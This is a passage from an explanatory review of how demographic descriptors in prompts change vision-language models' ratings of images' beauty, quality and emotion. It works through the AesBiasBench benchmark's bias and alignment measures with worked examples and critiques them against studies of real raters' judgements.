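# Demographic descriptors in prompts and the image judgements of vision-language models

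## What a demographic descriptor is and what identity invariance would require

A vision-language model, also called a multimodal model, takes an image and text as input and answers in text. People can ask it to judge a photograph as raters in a psychology laboratory do, by saying how beautiful it is, how it makes a viewer feel, or how safe the street in it seems. The model's rating can change when the prompt also includes a demographic descriptor, which is a word or phrase that states a trait such as gender, age or level of education. Researchers disagree about what this change means, partly because they use one name for different things they test.

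### From an image and a prompt to a rating

A language model represents each token, a word or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers. For the model to process an image, the image must be converted into lists of the same kind. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how this works in Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google. A separate network, the vision encoder, divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. Averaging over neighbouring patches reduces these to 256 visual tokens, and a linear projection converts them to the length the language model uses. They then join the text tokens in the prompt. According to *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), every image token in Gemma 3 can draw on every other image token, so the whole picture is available to the model at each stage.

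Vision-language models process images in different ways. In the newer Gemma 4, the maximum number of visual tokens is 70, 140, 280, 560 or 1,120. The version with 12 billion parameters has no vision encoder. Instead, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), a single matrix multiplication converts patches of 48 by 48 pixels into input for the language model.

In a model built like Gemma 3, the encoder receives only the image, so the words "As a woman" cannot alter the 256 visual tokens it passes to the language model. Only the language model processes text and image together, and their order may matter there because a token can normally be influenced only by earlier tokens. In *Telling Is Not Seeing*, Chen (2026) put the description of a viewer before the image so that the description could influence how the language model processed the image tokens.

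The model outputs a probability for each possible next token. Two common ways to get a rating from these probabilities are greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token, and sampling, which draws one at random according to the probabilities. When sampling, a higher temperature setting makes less probable tokens more likely to be drawn. Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Affect Analysis*, had models rate how strongly an image would evoke an emotion, on scales from 1 to 7 or 1 to 9, with one token per answer. They sampled each rating 50 times at a temperature of 0.5, since about 50 people had rated each image, and took the mean and the spread. They use the spread as a proxy for disagreement among people but do not claim that it models that disagreement.

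Greedy decoding can hide an effect of a descriptor that repeated sampling would show. Suppose the probability of the answer "positive" is 0.70 under a plain prompt and 0.56 once the prompt mentions a woman. Greedy decoding returns "positive" both times, but fifty draws would return it about 35 times under the plain prompt and 28 times under the other. Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad (2026) acknowledge in *Agreement Is Not Fidelity* that their own greedy ratings miss the effect of a description that shifts the probabilities without changing the top answer.

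Such ratings have several possible uses. Li, Po and colleagues (2025), in *AesBiasBench*, mention image retrieval, photo ranking and creative recommendation. Emotion researchers want to predict how viewers will respond to a picture. Beneduce, Lepri and Luca (2025), in *Multimodal Large Language Models Predict Urban Safety Perception*, used models to judge from street-view photographs of 56 cities whether a place looks safe. Another proposed use is a synthetic audience, in which one model answers many times, each time as a different viewer, to forecast how a group will react to an image. Chen applies this idea to design, asking whether a person with low vision can read the sign and whether a deaf viewer can keep up with the subtitles. User studies that answer such questions are slow and expensive.

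The audience idea comes from work on text. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) note in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* that a growing number of studies use persona prompts to replace or supplement human survey respondents. These prompts include descriptors because standing in for a particular respondent requires a description of that person, while predicting an average rating does not.

### Three people a descriptor can describe

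A demographic descriptor such as "woman" may describe a viewer the model is to imitate, the user who is asking, or the person the judgement is about. Its role in the prompt is quite different in each case.

In a persona prompt, the user asks the model to answer as a particular kind of person, as in "As a woman, please rate this photograph from 1 to 10." Li and colleagues open their prompts this way and delete the opening clause to make the default prompt. Ridoy, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, ask the model to imagine being in a given age band and to respond from that group's perspective. Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad supply a card copied from a real rater's record. For one of their datasets, the card covers age, gender, education, experience with art and photography, and five personality scores. They instruct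 the model to let these attributes shape what the viewer notices and how generous the viewer is. If the rating changes under a persona prompt, the model has followed its instructions.

A prompt can also ask the model to estimate a group's answers, as in "What percentage of women would call this photograph beautiful?" Chen distinguishes this from asking the model to answer as a member of the group. For a model M and an image xᵢ, M(xᵢ, p_g) is an answer given as a person from group g, while M(xᵢ, q_g) is an estimate of how group g answered. An estimate is a claim about people that can be true or false, and a model could get it right without being able to answer as one of them.

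The prompt "I am a 65-year-old woman. Is this photograph good enough to frame?" describes the user. It doesn't ask the model to imitate anyone, and it is less obvious whether the answer should change. The user may want advice that suits her, or she may only want to know about the photograph. Most of the careful work on descriptions of the user concerns text-only models. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) describes a note that reads "User is a Black male", placed before the question in the style of a chatbot's stored memory. It also describes less direct signals, such as a first name, a dialect or an earlier conversation. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compares a statement in the user's own message with one in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the conversation.

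A descriptor can describe the person whom the judgement concerns, as in "The patient is a Black woman. What is the most likely diagnosis from this scan?" *MedQA-MM* (2026) includes tests that add one such descriptor to a medical case and compare the model's answers before and after. In *ModSCAN*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024) made the descriptor the answer instead. They generated pictures of subjects such as messy rooms and luxury cars, and filtered out any with people in them. Models then completed sentences such as "The owner of this room is a" with "male" or "female", offered in random order, though nothing in the picture supported either choice.

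Some real prompts mix roles. *Hearsay* (2026) uses the words "I am a", followed by an age, a race and a sex, and then asks for a diagnosis from "my" chest X-ray, brain scan or skin mole, though no image is attached. The user and the patient are the same person, so a change in the answer could reflect either role. The emotion task of Li and colleagues mixes roles less obviously, by asking for the emotion an image "evokes or conveys". Ridoy and colleagues point out that these can differ, since a model might recognise sadness in a person in the picture and predict some other feeling in the person looking at it. For example, a photograph of a crying child conveys the same sadness whoever looks at it, but a woman and a man may react to it differently.

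### Identity invariance, strict and weak

Identity invariance is the property that the judgement of an image stays the same whatever descriptor the prompt states. Li and colleagues write M(i, t, g) = k to mean that model M, given image i, task t and identity g, returns answer k. Leaving out g gives the default prompt. The strict condition is then

P(M(i, t, g) = k) = P(M(i, t) = k), for every answer k and every identity g.

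In words, the distribution of answers with a stated identity equals the distribution without one. A weaker condition compares the stated identities only with each other:

P(M(i, t, g) = k) = P(M(i, t, g′) = k), for every answer k and every pair of identities g and g′.

Any model that meets the strict condition also meets the weak one, since distributions that all equal the default must equal each other. But a model can meet the weak condition without meeting the strict one, for example if the probability of "positive" is 0.70 by default and 0.60 for both "As a man" and "As a woman". Here, taking on a persona lowers the rating, but the persona's gender makes no difference. Meeting the weak condition may be enough for someone worried that the model treats men and women differently, but not for someone who wants to use the default rating as everybody's rating.

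The strict condition also requires a clean default for comparison. Deleting only the descriptor provides one, at least in wording. Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad's persona-free prompt instead casts the model as an impartial judge and asks for a typical viewer's rating. As they acknowledge, a difference between their two prompts cannot be attributed to the persona card alone.

Both conditions apply to a single image. The main frequency measure in AesBiasBench instead counts answers over a whole set. It compares the share of each answer that an identity receives across all the images with the share for all identities together. This tests the weak condition only on totals, which can hide changes in the answers for individual images. If a model splits 100 images evenly between "positive" and "negative", and a descriptor flips ten of them in each direction, the totals stay the same even though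 20 answers have changed.

| | Positive with descriptor | Negative with descriptor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive by default | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Negative by default | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The split is 50/50 before and after, so a comparison of totals finds no effect. Yet 20 judgements have moved, and if the point of the exercise was to rank photographs, those 20 are the ones that matter. Chen makes the same observation about mistakes: a model and a person can each miss 40 photos out of 100 without missing the same ones. The remedy there is a statistic, κ, that measures agreement beyond chance,

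κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp),

where c_obs is the observed share of agreement and c_exp the share to expect if the two sets of answers were independent. It works just as well for the table above. The default and the descriptor agree on 80 images, chance alone would give 50, and κ comes to 0.30/0.50 = 0.60. Full invariance would give 1.

Some answers change even when the prompt stays the same. Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad ran the same personas twice with effectively greedy decoding, and 12 to 21% of the matched ratings differed. They suspect rounding in the hardware's arithmetic but did not isolate the cause. Their scales are finer than a choice between "positive" and "negative", so a two-way judgement would probably flip less often. Still, a count of 20 flips in 100 is hard to interpret without running the default prompt twice and counting the flips between those runs. A workable version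 of the strict condition would require that answers with a descriptor differ from the default answers no more than two runs of the default prompt differ from each other.

### Accuracy, responsiveness and fidelity

Invariance concerns only whether ratings change. When the model is prompted to imitate a viewer, we can also test whether its ratings change as such viewers' ratings do, which takes more than one measurement. Ridoy and colleagues distinguish three properties.

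Competence, or accuracy on pooled ratings, is how closely the model's default ratings match human ratings averaged over all raters. Responsiveness is how much the model's ratings change when the experimenter adds or swaps a descriptor. Fidelity is how well that change matches the measured difference between real groups' ratings of the same images.

The first is weak evidence for the third because averaging over all raters removes the difference that the descriptor is supposed to bring out. The raters may also not be very diverse. The 204 people who rated the Nencki Affective Picture System, a standard set of photographs for emotion research, were on average 23.9 years old. A model could match their average ratings perfectly and still be entirely wrong about how older people would rate the photographs.

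A small example with invented numbers shows all three properties. Equal numbers of young and older people rate three photographs for valence, or pleasantness, from 1 to 7. A model rates the same photographs under a default prompt and two persona prompts.

| Photograph | Young viewers | Older viewers | Pooled | Model, default | Model, young persona | Model, older persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
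| Garden | 5.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Fairground ride | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Wrecked car | 2.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 |

The default ratings equal the pooled ratings exactly, so accuracy is perfect. The model is also responsive, since changing the persona from young to older moves every rating by between 0.6 and 1.0 points. On average, older viewers rate the three photographs 0.2 points lower than young viewers, and the change of persona lowers the model's ratings by the same amount. Chen divides the model's average change by the human one to get a relative effect, which would be 1 for this model, meaning that its ratings change as much as people's do on average.

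With the older persona, the model is still wrong about the garden and the ride, where the two age groups differ most. Across the three photographs, the correlation between the model's changes and the human differences is about −0.79. A care home that used the older persona to choose a hallway picture would hang the fairground ride, which its residents like less than the garden, whereas the model would have chosen the garden with the default prompt.

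Measuring fidelity on real data takes more care, because a simple offset can produce a good correlation. If one group rates everything a little higher, a model that adds a fixed amount for that group will seem to agree with it. Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad therefore also report the agreement that remains after they subtract the average gap between each pair of groups. Ridoy and colleagues remove whatever an image's general pleasantness can predict, because the human age differences in their data closely follow pleasantness, which a model can estimate from the picture without using any information about age.

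Fidelity and invariance conflict only when groups rate an image differently, because a model that gives the same rating for every persona must then get at least one group wrong. This applies when the model is asked to imitate a group. When the descriptor instead describes a patient or a tenant, there are no group ratings to match, and the natural comparison is with counterfactual fairness, which requires that a decision about a person be the same as it would have been had they belonged to another group.

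The shifts that researchers have measured can be read in three ways. Li and colleagues take a model's sensitivity to descriptors as a sign that it lacks neutral behaviour. Ridoy and colleagues treat a shift as evidence only that the model followed the instruction, and hold that its value depends on how it compares with the judgements of real viewers of the same images. The third reading is that there is little shift to explain, and that part of it comes from the wording. This reading gets some support from Nowicki and colleagues, who found small and inconsistent effects when they added raters' backgrounds to the prompt.

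## The case that the shifts show an absence of neutral behaviour

Li and colleagues make the fullest argument for treating these shifts as a fault. Their benchmark, AesBiasBench, measures how much a stated identity changes a model's judgement of an image. They tested 19 vision-language models on 31,220 photographs and took the results to indicate "the absence of neutral or identity-invariant behavior".

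When the prompt describes nobody, the models' answers fit some groups of people better than others, so on this argument the default already favours some groups' tastes. Adding a descriptor changes the answers, and on emotion the group they fit best switches from women to men. If both findings hold, a user who wants a judgement that belongs to no particular group can't get one with or without a descriptor.

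### Photographs, raters and prompts

The photographs come from PARA, a dataset that Yang, Xu and colleagues assembled to study how taste differs from person to person (*Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment with Rich Attributes*, 2022). About 28,000 are Flickr photographs under Creative Commons licences. The other 3,000 or so, from the photo site Unsplash and older image-quality datasets, help balance the spread of high and low scores.

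PARA's photographs were rated by 438 people, about 26 for each photograph. They scored each photograph's beauty and technical quality from 1 to 5, chose one dominant emotion from a list of eight, and gave their age, gender, education and experience with art and photography. Yang and colleagues hired only people who had worked in data annotation for at least half a year, full-time or part-time. The women in PARA are therefore all paid data annotators, so a model that seems to share their taste may not share the taste of women in general.

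Li and colleagues gave each model three tasks: aesthetic perception, aesthetic assessment and aesthetic empathy, or more plainly, quality, appeal and emotion. The quality task covers features such as sharpness, exposure and colour balance, and the appeal task covers composition and overall attractiveness. For both, the model must answer "positive", "normal" or "negative". For the emotion task, it chooses from the same eight options that PARA's raters had: amusement, excitement, contentment, awe, disgust, sadness, fear and neutral. To compare the three-way answers with human scores, Li and colleagues divided the 1-to-5 scale into equal thirds, counting averages up to 2.33 as negative, those above 2.33 and up to 3.67 as normal, and higher ones as positive.

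The descriptors cover two genders, five age bands between 18 and 40, and five levels of education: junior high school, senior high school, technical secondary school, junior college and university. Each persona prompt names one descriptor in its opening clause. With the default prompt, there are 13 prompts for each task. If every prompt was used with every photograph, as the method diagram indicates, each model gave about 1.2 million answers.

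Both versions of the prompt end with a note telling the model not to reveal that it uses additional information and to "only use it implicitly". The default prompt contains no such information, so only in a persona prompt does the note instruct the model to use a descriptor without mentioning it.

The models include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, along with six sizes of the open-weight InternVL2.5 and two of Qwen2.5-VL. Nearly all date from 2024 and early 2025, and their developers have since replaced them with several newer generations.

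### Two measures of bias and one of fit

The main measure of bias is Identity Frequency Disparity, or IFD, the comparison of answer totals described earlier:

IFD(t) = 1 / (n_C × n_O) × Σ_k Σ_C Σ_g |p(g,k) − p(C,k)|

Here t is the task, k runs over the possible answers, C over the three categories (gender, age, education) and g over the identities within a category. The share of answer k is p(g,k) under identity g and p(C,k) over the whole category. There are n_C categories and n_O possible answers.

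Take an invented case in which a model judges the appeal of 100 photographs twice, once as each gender.

| | Positive | Normal | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| "As a male" | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| "As a female" | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Share over both | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

The male answers deviate from the joint shares by 0.05, 0 and 0.05, a total of 0.10. The female answers deviate by the same amount, so gender adds 0.20 to the sum. If the five age bands add 0.40 and the five education levels add 0.30, the sum is 0.90. Dividing this by nine (three categories times three answers) gives an IFD of 0.10.

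The formula divides by the number of answers and categories but not by the number of identities, so that 0.10 is not an average gap of ten percentage points. The highest score this design allows is about 1.64 with three possible answers and 0.75 with eight. The same total deviation of 0.90 would give an IFD of 0.04 on the emotion task, because the divisor there is 24 instead of 9. Li and colleagues report lower IFD scores on emotion and take them as evidence that the models are fairer there, but some of the drop comes from the larger divisor.

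The second measure of bias, Normalized Representation Disparity (NRD), is based on each identity's share of a given answer, such as the share of all "fear" answers to animal photographs that came from the female persona. With no bias, each of the n_G identities in a category should account for 1/n_G of those answers.

NRD(t) = 1/n_O × Σ_k √[ 1/n_G × Σ_g Σ_m (q(g,k,m) − 1/n_G)² ]

In this formula, m runs over nine types of photograph, such as portraits, plants and night scenes, and q(g,k,m) is identity g's share of the answers k for photographs of type m. NRD is sensitive to rare answers. If a model answers "disgust" only four times for plant photographs, three times as a woman and once as a man, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, and they count as much as the same split across thousands of answers. This may be why emotion, which has eight choices, shows the strongest bias of any task under NRD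 but little bias under IFD.

NRD also tends to be higher for categories with fewer identities. Suppose the two genders split every answer 55 to 45 in all nine types, so that each is 10% above or below its equal share. NRD is then 0.15. If five age bands have shares of 22, 22, 20, 18 and 18%, four of them also differ from an equal share by 10%, but NRD is about 0.05. Li and colleagues find that gender has notably higher NRD than age or education in every model and conclude that gender is a major influence on the answers. It may be, but its NRD would be higher even if all three mattered equally, because gender has only two identities.

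Their measure of fit with people is the Aesthetic Alignment Score, or AAS. They turn the model's answer and the group's label into lists with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for every other, then compute the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard distance between two probability distributions. The similarity score is

S(g) = 1 − JS(model, group g),

and the alignment score is the difference from the category's average:

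AAS(g) = S(g) − S̄.

With lists of this kind, the divergence for a single photograph is 0 if the model and the group chose the same option and log 2 if they did not (1 in base 2, or 0.69 with natural logarithms). Averaged over photographs, S is therefore the share of matching answers on a slightly different scale. A model that answers "awe" where women answered "contentment" gets the same score as one that answers "disgust".

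### Women fit best by default, men once gender is stated

The results look striking when counted by model. For each category, the table shows which group most often had the highest alignment score and, in brackets, for how many of the 19 models it did.

| | Quality | Appeal | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, default prompt | women (17) | women (17) | women (17) |
| Gender, stated in prompt | women (15) | women (14) | men (17) |
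| Age, default prompt | 22–25 (12) | 22–25 (17) | 18–21 (8) |
| Age, stated in prompt | 22–25 (10) | 22–25 (15) | 30–34 (8) |
| Education, default prompt | technical secondary (7) | university (17) | junior high (7) |
| Education, stated in prompt | junior high or junior college (7) | university (10) | university (6) |

In judgements of appeal, the same 17 of the 19 models fit women best, people aged 22 to 25 best and university graduates best. If a coin toss decided each model's best-fitting gender, 17 or more would fit women best about once in 2,700 tries. The models come from competing developers in several countries, so the pattern doesn't come from one company's training method.

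The direction of the shifts also supports the argument. In the emotion task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered "fear" more often when the prompt described someone who was young, female or had little schooling. Random sensitivity to extra words would be unlikely to produce this pattern. Li and colleagues interpret it as a stereotype that the model applies to whoever the prompt describes.

Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad tested how well a rater's recorded profile predicts the difference between that person's scores on 2,000 PARA photographs and each photograph's average. For raters whom the regression had not seen, the full profile did worse than predicting the same constant for everybody. Age was the most useful single item and explained 0.4% of the variance. If a rater's profile predicts so little about their scores, a model whose scores change a lot with the descriptor has probably picked up beliefs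 about groups rather than the groups' taste. However, the test covers appeal rather than emotion, and it could detect only a general tendency to score high or low. It would miss, for example, a group that likes portraits more and night scenes less.

The third result is that IFD on PARA falls steadily within the InternVL2.5 family as the models grow from 1 to 38 billion parameters. Li and colleagues suggest that broader and more balanced training data may help explain the trend, along with the number of parameters. They describe the trend as increasing fairness, but a model that answers "positive" to every photograph would also score 0, the best possible IFD.

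### The switch on emotion is mostly a loss of fit with women

The switch from women to men on emotion is the most important part of the argument, and Li and colleagues report figures for it from 15 of the 19 models. The figures below are the changes in similarity score when a gender is added to the prompt, ordered by the change for women.

| Model | Fit with men | Fit with women | Relative gain for men |
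|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +0.027 | −0.378 | 0.405 |
| InternVL2.5-2B | +0.019 | −0.197 | 0.216 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +0.118 | −0.117 | 0.235 |
| GLM-4V-9B | −0.074 | −0.102 | 0.027 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | −0.054 | −0.075 | 0.021 |
| GPT-4o | +0.040 | −0.075 | 0.114 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | −0.016 | −0.032 | 0.016 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | −0.011 | −0.029 | 0.018 |
| InternVL2.5-1B | +0.022 | −0.024 | 0.046 |
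| mPLUG-Owl3 | −0.005 | −0.023 | 0.018 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | −0.001 | −0.013 | 0.012 |
| InternVL2.5-4B | +0.009 | −0.002 | 0.011 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | +0.007 | −0.002 | 0.010 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | +0.033 | +0.020 | 0.013 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +0.029 | +0.020 | 0.009 |

Li and colleagues describe this as responses becoming more aligned with male preferences. The responses fit men better than women mainly because of a decline in the fit with women, which falls in 13 of the 15 models and by an average of 0.07 across all 15. The fit with men improves in 9 models, but the average gain across all 15 is only 0.01, most of it from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

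The meaning of this switch depends on which answers Li and colleagues compared with which labels, which they don't specify. The natural reading of their method is that they compared the answers given "As a male" with men's labels and those given "As a female" with women's. If so, the models imitate men somewhat better than they imitate women, and telling a model to answer as a woman usually makes it worse at predicting women's emotions. The switch would not mean that a model answering as a woman gave men's emotional responses. The "fear" answers Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave as a woman suggest how this could happen. If the female persona answers "fear" to photographs that women in PARA labelled neutral, its agreement with women must fall.

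The models also differ widely, which the averages obscure. Gemini 2.0 Flash, InternVL2.5-2B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet account for about two thirds of the net loss of fit with women. The median loss is only 0.03, and the last column is below 0.03 for ten of the 15 models.

Those small numbers limit how strong the default preference for women can have been. With 17 models favouring women before and 17 favouring men after, at least 15 of the 19 must have switched, and at least 11 of these are in the table. Only five models there have a relative gain for men above 0.03, so at least six must have switched with a smaller gain. Their initial preference for women must therefore also have been below 0.03, which on Li and colleagues' similarity score corresponds to three or four photographs in a hundred. The counts of "17 of 19" thus include at least six models that moved from a slight preference for women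 to a slight preference for men.

For the three models at the top of the table, however, the evidence against identity invariance is stronger than Li and colleagues suggest. Similarity is a rescaled share of matching answers, so for it to fall by 0.378, Gemini 2.0 Flash must have chosen a different emotion for at least 38% of the photographs when the prompt described a woman. The same reasoning gives a minimum of 20% for InternVL2.5-2B and 12% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For nine of the other models, the minimum is about 3% or less. The true share may be much higher, because changes towards and away from the group's label cancel out, but the table doesn't show whether it is.

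The comparison with the default prompt makes these figures persuasive. Li and colleagues state the strict form of invariance as their ideal, but the IFD formula does not use the default answers. In the invented example with 50 and 60 positive answers, IFD would be the same whether the default prompt had produced 55 or 95. The benchmark includes default answers for every photograph, so measuring the strict condition requires no new model runs except a repeat of the default prompt. Li and colleagues report neither repeated runs nor confidence intervals.

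### Why some group always comes first

The first half of the argument, that the default leans towards young women with degrees, rests on the alignment score (AAS). For gender, the average of the two similarity scores lies midway between them, so AAS for women is half the difference between women's similarity and men's, and AAS for men is the negative of that. The score therefore favours one gender unless there is an exact tie. A model that matches women on 61% of photographs and men on 60% counts as one model for women, and so does a model that matches women on 80% and men on 40%.

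The 19 models are also not 19 separate pieces of evidence. Six are sizes of InternVL2.5 and two are sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. More importantly, all of them are compared with the same human labels. If something about women's labels in PARA makes them easier to match, every model will tend to match them better than men's, however it tends to rate images.

One thing that could do this is the number of raters. An average over many people contains less noise than an average over a few. Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad put the reliability of a single PARA rating at 0.47, where 1 would mean that two raters always agree. By the standard formula, the reliability of an average over n raters is then

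0.47n / (1 + 0.47(n − 1)).

For 26 raters this gives a reliability of 0.96, which matches the measured value. Suppose that 18 of the 26 were women and 8 were men. The women's average would have a reliability of 0.94 and the men's 0.88, so a model that predicted the shared part of people's taste equally well for both groups would still match the women's average more closely. For an education level with two raters per photograph, the reliability is 0.64. The gap between large and small groups would be wide enough to decide the ranking for many models.

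It is hard to check whether PARA's mix of raters has this shape. Yang and colleagues say they chose raters to be diverse in age, gender, education and personality, but they show the proportions only in pie charts. Li and colleagues don't report how many raters each group's label is based on. One could settle the question by drawing the same number of raters from each group for every photograph and recomputing the scores.

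A second possibility is that a model matches one group better only because it is lenient. If women label 60% of photographs positive and men label 55% positive, a model that answers "positive" to everything will match women on 60% of photographs and men on 55%. AAS would then score the model as closer to women's taste, even though its answers don't depend on the pictures. The legends in the published version of AesBiasBench suggest this may be happening. Li and colleagues report that, on appeal, all 19 models follow one of two patterns. Seventeen fit women, people aged 22 to 25 and university graduates best, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and GLM-4V-9B fit men, people aged 30 to 34 and people with a senior high school education best. Nineteen models with independent tastes should vary more than that, but two patterns would result if lenient models matched the lenient groups and strict models matched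 the strict ones. This is a guess that would need the groups' average scores to confirm.

The findings on education are the weakest. By default, 17 models fit university graduates best on appeal, but on quality the most common best fit is technical secondary school, with 7 models. Yang and colleagues found an extremely high correlation between human scores for beauty and technical quality in PARA, so a model that really shared graduates' taste should fit them best on both. The same should hold if graduates led on appeal only because there were more of them. On emotion, the most common best fit is junior high school by default, with 7 models, and university when the prompt states the education level, with 6. With five levels to choose from, 6 or 7 models out of 19 is weak agreement.

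When the prompt stated a descriptor, the models also varied more in which group they fit best. The number whose appeal judgements best matched those of university graduates fell from 17 to 10, and the number that best matched women's fell from 17 to 14. Li and colleagues rightly take this as further evidence that the models are sensitive to identity. But if uniform agreement with one group was a sign of bias in the default answers, then less agreement should count as an improvement, and Li and colleagues don't treat it as one.

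### The same measures on paintings

Li and colleagues repeated part of the work on LAPIS, a set of 11,723 artworks, each scored from 0 to 100 by about 24 people. It records raters' nationality and interest in art as well as their age, gender and education. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) attributes 62% of the variance in the ratings to individual differences, and finds that these are stable. Raters' preference for abstract over figurative art in one half of the works correlates at 0.96 with their preference in the other half. If descriptors captured much of what divides viewers, LAPIS would be a good place to see it.

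The switch was tested on seven models, and only on the appeal task, not on emotion. By default, five of the seven models gave judgements closest to those of people with a bachelor's degree, and five gave judgements closest to those of Europeans. Adding the descriptor changed little. The similarity score of the best-fitting group moved by less than 0.07 in every case, and usually by less than 0.03.

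The paper labels these scores AAS, but they can't be AAS as the paper defines it. AAS is a group's similarity minus the average over its category. With five levels of education, the largest possible AAS is 0.8, which requires a perfect match with one level and none with the other four. Two of the default values for education are 0.815 and 0.818, so the scores must be raw similarities. The charts of the PARA results must also show raw similarities, because their axes run from 0.2 to 1.0 for both men and women, and one gender's AAS is always negative when the other's is positive. The mislabelling doesn't change which group ranks first, but it affects how large the differences seem. An AAS of 0.8 would be an overwhelming lead over the other groups, whereas a group with a similarity of 0.8 may be only 0.01 ahead of another.

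The LAPIS results for education show that the best-fitting group can change even when its similarity score barely does. Stating the level of education in the prompt changed which level fit best in four of the seven models. In InternVL2.5-8B, the best fit went from doctorate to master's degree, while the score stayed at 0.595. In the other three models where the level changed, the best-fitting group's score changed by 0.03 or less.

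A further problem is that a group of one or two raters can easily come first or last in a ranking because of what those people happen to like. Qwen2.5-VL-7B best fit people with only primary education and, among regions, people from Oceania, but Li and colleagues don't give the number of raters in either group. In an audit of a different model on LAPIS, Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad found that the nationalities whose scores the model most overestimated and most underestimated each had a single rater, one Tunisian and one Turkish. The two were half the length of the scale apart, while the spread among the seven nationalities with at least 20 raters was 0.06.

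The trend with size holds on LAPIS for one measure and breaks down for the other.

| InternVL2.5 on LAPIS | 2B | 4B | 8B | 26B | 38B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFD | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| NRD, age | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| NRD, gender | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| NRD, region | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| NRD, education | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.48 |

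As InternVL2.5 models get larger, IFD falls at every step, but NRD falls at first and then rises. The model with 38 billion parameters has a higher NRD than the three mid-sized ones in every category. These figures contradict Li and colleagues' conclusion that larger models have lower scores on both measures, and they show that larger InternVL2.5 models are consistently fairer only if fairness is measured by IFD. A model can have a low IFD and a high NRD if it gives some answer rarely but very unevenly across identities. The raw counts would be needed to check whether that happened here.

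Training can change a model's IFD without changing its size. Q-Insight is a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained further with reinforcement learning to score images. Its IFD on LAPIS is 0.62, compared with 1.15 for the original. The extra training was meant to improve scoring, not fairness, so the lower sensitivity seems to be a side effect. NRD improved less clearly, falling for age and gender but rising for region and education.

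### From a shift to a missing neutral point

Li and colleagues say that their fixed wording lets them attribute any difference in the answers to the demographic descriptor. It does rule out differences in the task description, but the persona prompt both names a group and adds an opening clause that gives the model a role. AesBiasBench has no placebo descriptor, such as "As a person who lives at number 14", to separate the effects of these two changes. The comparison between "As a male" and "As a female" is cleaner because both prompts have the clause. This is an advantage of IFD, whatever its other faults, and it means that the extra clause alone can't explain the gender differences in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's "fear" answers.

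It is harder to conclude from this sensitivity that the models have what Li and colleagues call "latent social biases". A latent bias appears without anyone asking for it, but these prompts ask for an answer as a woman or as a man, and the closing note tells the model to use the information, so a shift may be mere compliance. Showing a stereotype requires comparing the models' answers with real people's. The emotion results do count against several models on that comparison, because stating the gender made their answers match women's less closely. Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad found something similar when they studied appeal. Descriptions of individual raters made Qwen2-VL-7B slightly worse at predicting the average score of PARA photographs, though their two prompts also differed in other ways.

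Li and colleagues count any consistent link between a judgement and a stated identity as aesthetic bias if the image stays the same, but they concede in their introduction that some of the variation may reflect the groups' real preferences. In their discussion they go further and say that some applications, such as recommendation systems, may need models to treat groups differently.

This is hard to reconcile with the remedies Li and colleagues propose. These include editing a model's internal representations to weaken the association between aesthetic preferences and demographic traits, and adding a penalty based on their bias measures during further training. A penalty on IFD would reward a model for ignoring the opening clause. A photo service that wanted to recommend different pictures to a 20-year-old and a 40-year-old would then have a model that could not distinguish between the two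 users. Li and colleagues say developers should consider fairness and alignment together and choose between them according to the use.

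## The case that a shift should be judged against real viewers

A photo service that asks a model to answer as a 70-year-old wants the answer to change wherever 70-year-olds see a picture differently. On this view, a persona prompt is an instruction, and a model that gives every persona the same rating has failed to follow it. A shift in the rating is an error only if it goes in the wrong direction or occurs on the wrong pictures, and the only way to find out is to compare the model's ratings with those that the people described in the prompt give the same pictures.

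Models can still fail under this defence of persona prompts, because it requires the shifts in their judgements to match differences among real viewers. Ridoy and colleagues tested this for age, with 17 models and 900 photographs, and found almost no match. Someone who rejects Li and colleagues' standard of invariance may therefore still agree with them that the shifts are a problem, on the grounds that they are inaccurate.

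### Photographs already rated by people of different ages

The human ratings come from OASIS, a free set of 900 colour photographs of people, animals, objects and scenes. Kurdi, Lozano and Banaji built it for emotion research and described it in *Introducing the Open Affective Standardized Image Set (OASIS)* (2016). Through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, 822 Americans aged 18 to 74 rated the photographs in 2015. Each person saw one of four lists of 225 photographs and rated either valence or arousal (the intensity of the response) on a seven-point scale. Each photograph received about 103 valence ratings. The raters were more liberal, White, educated and well-off than the US population.

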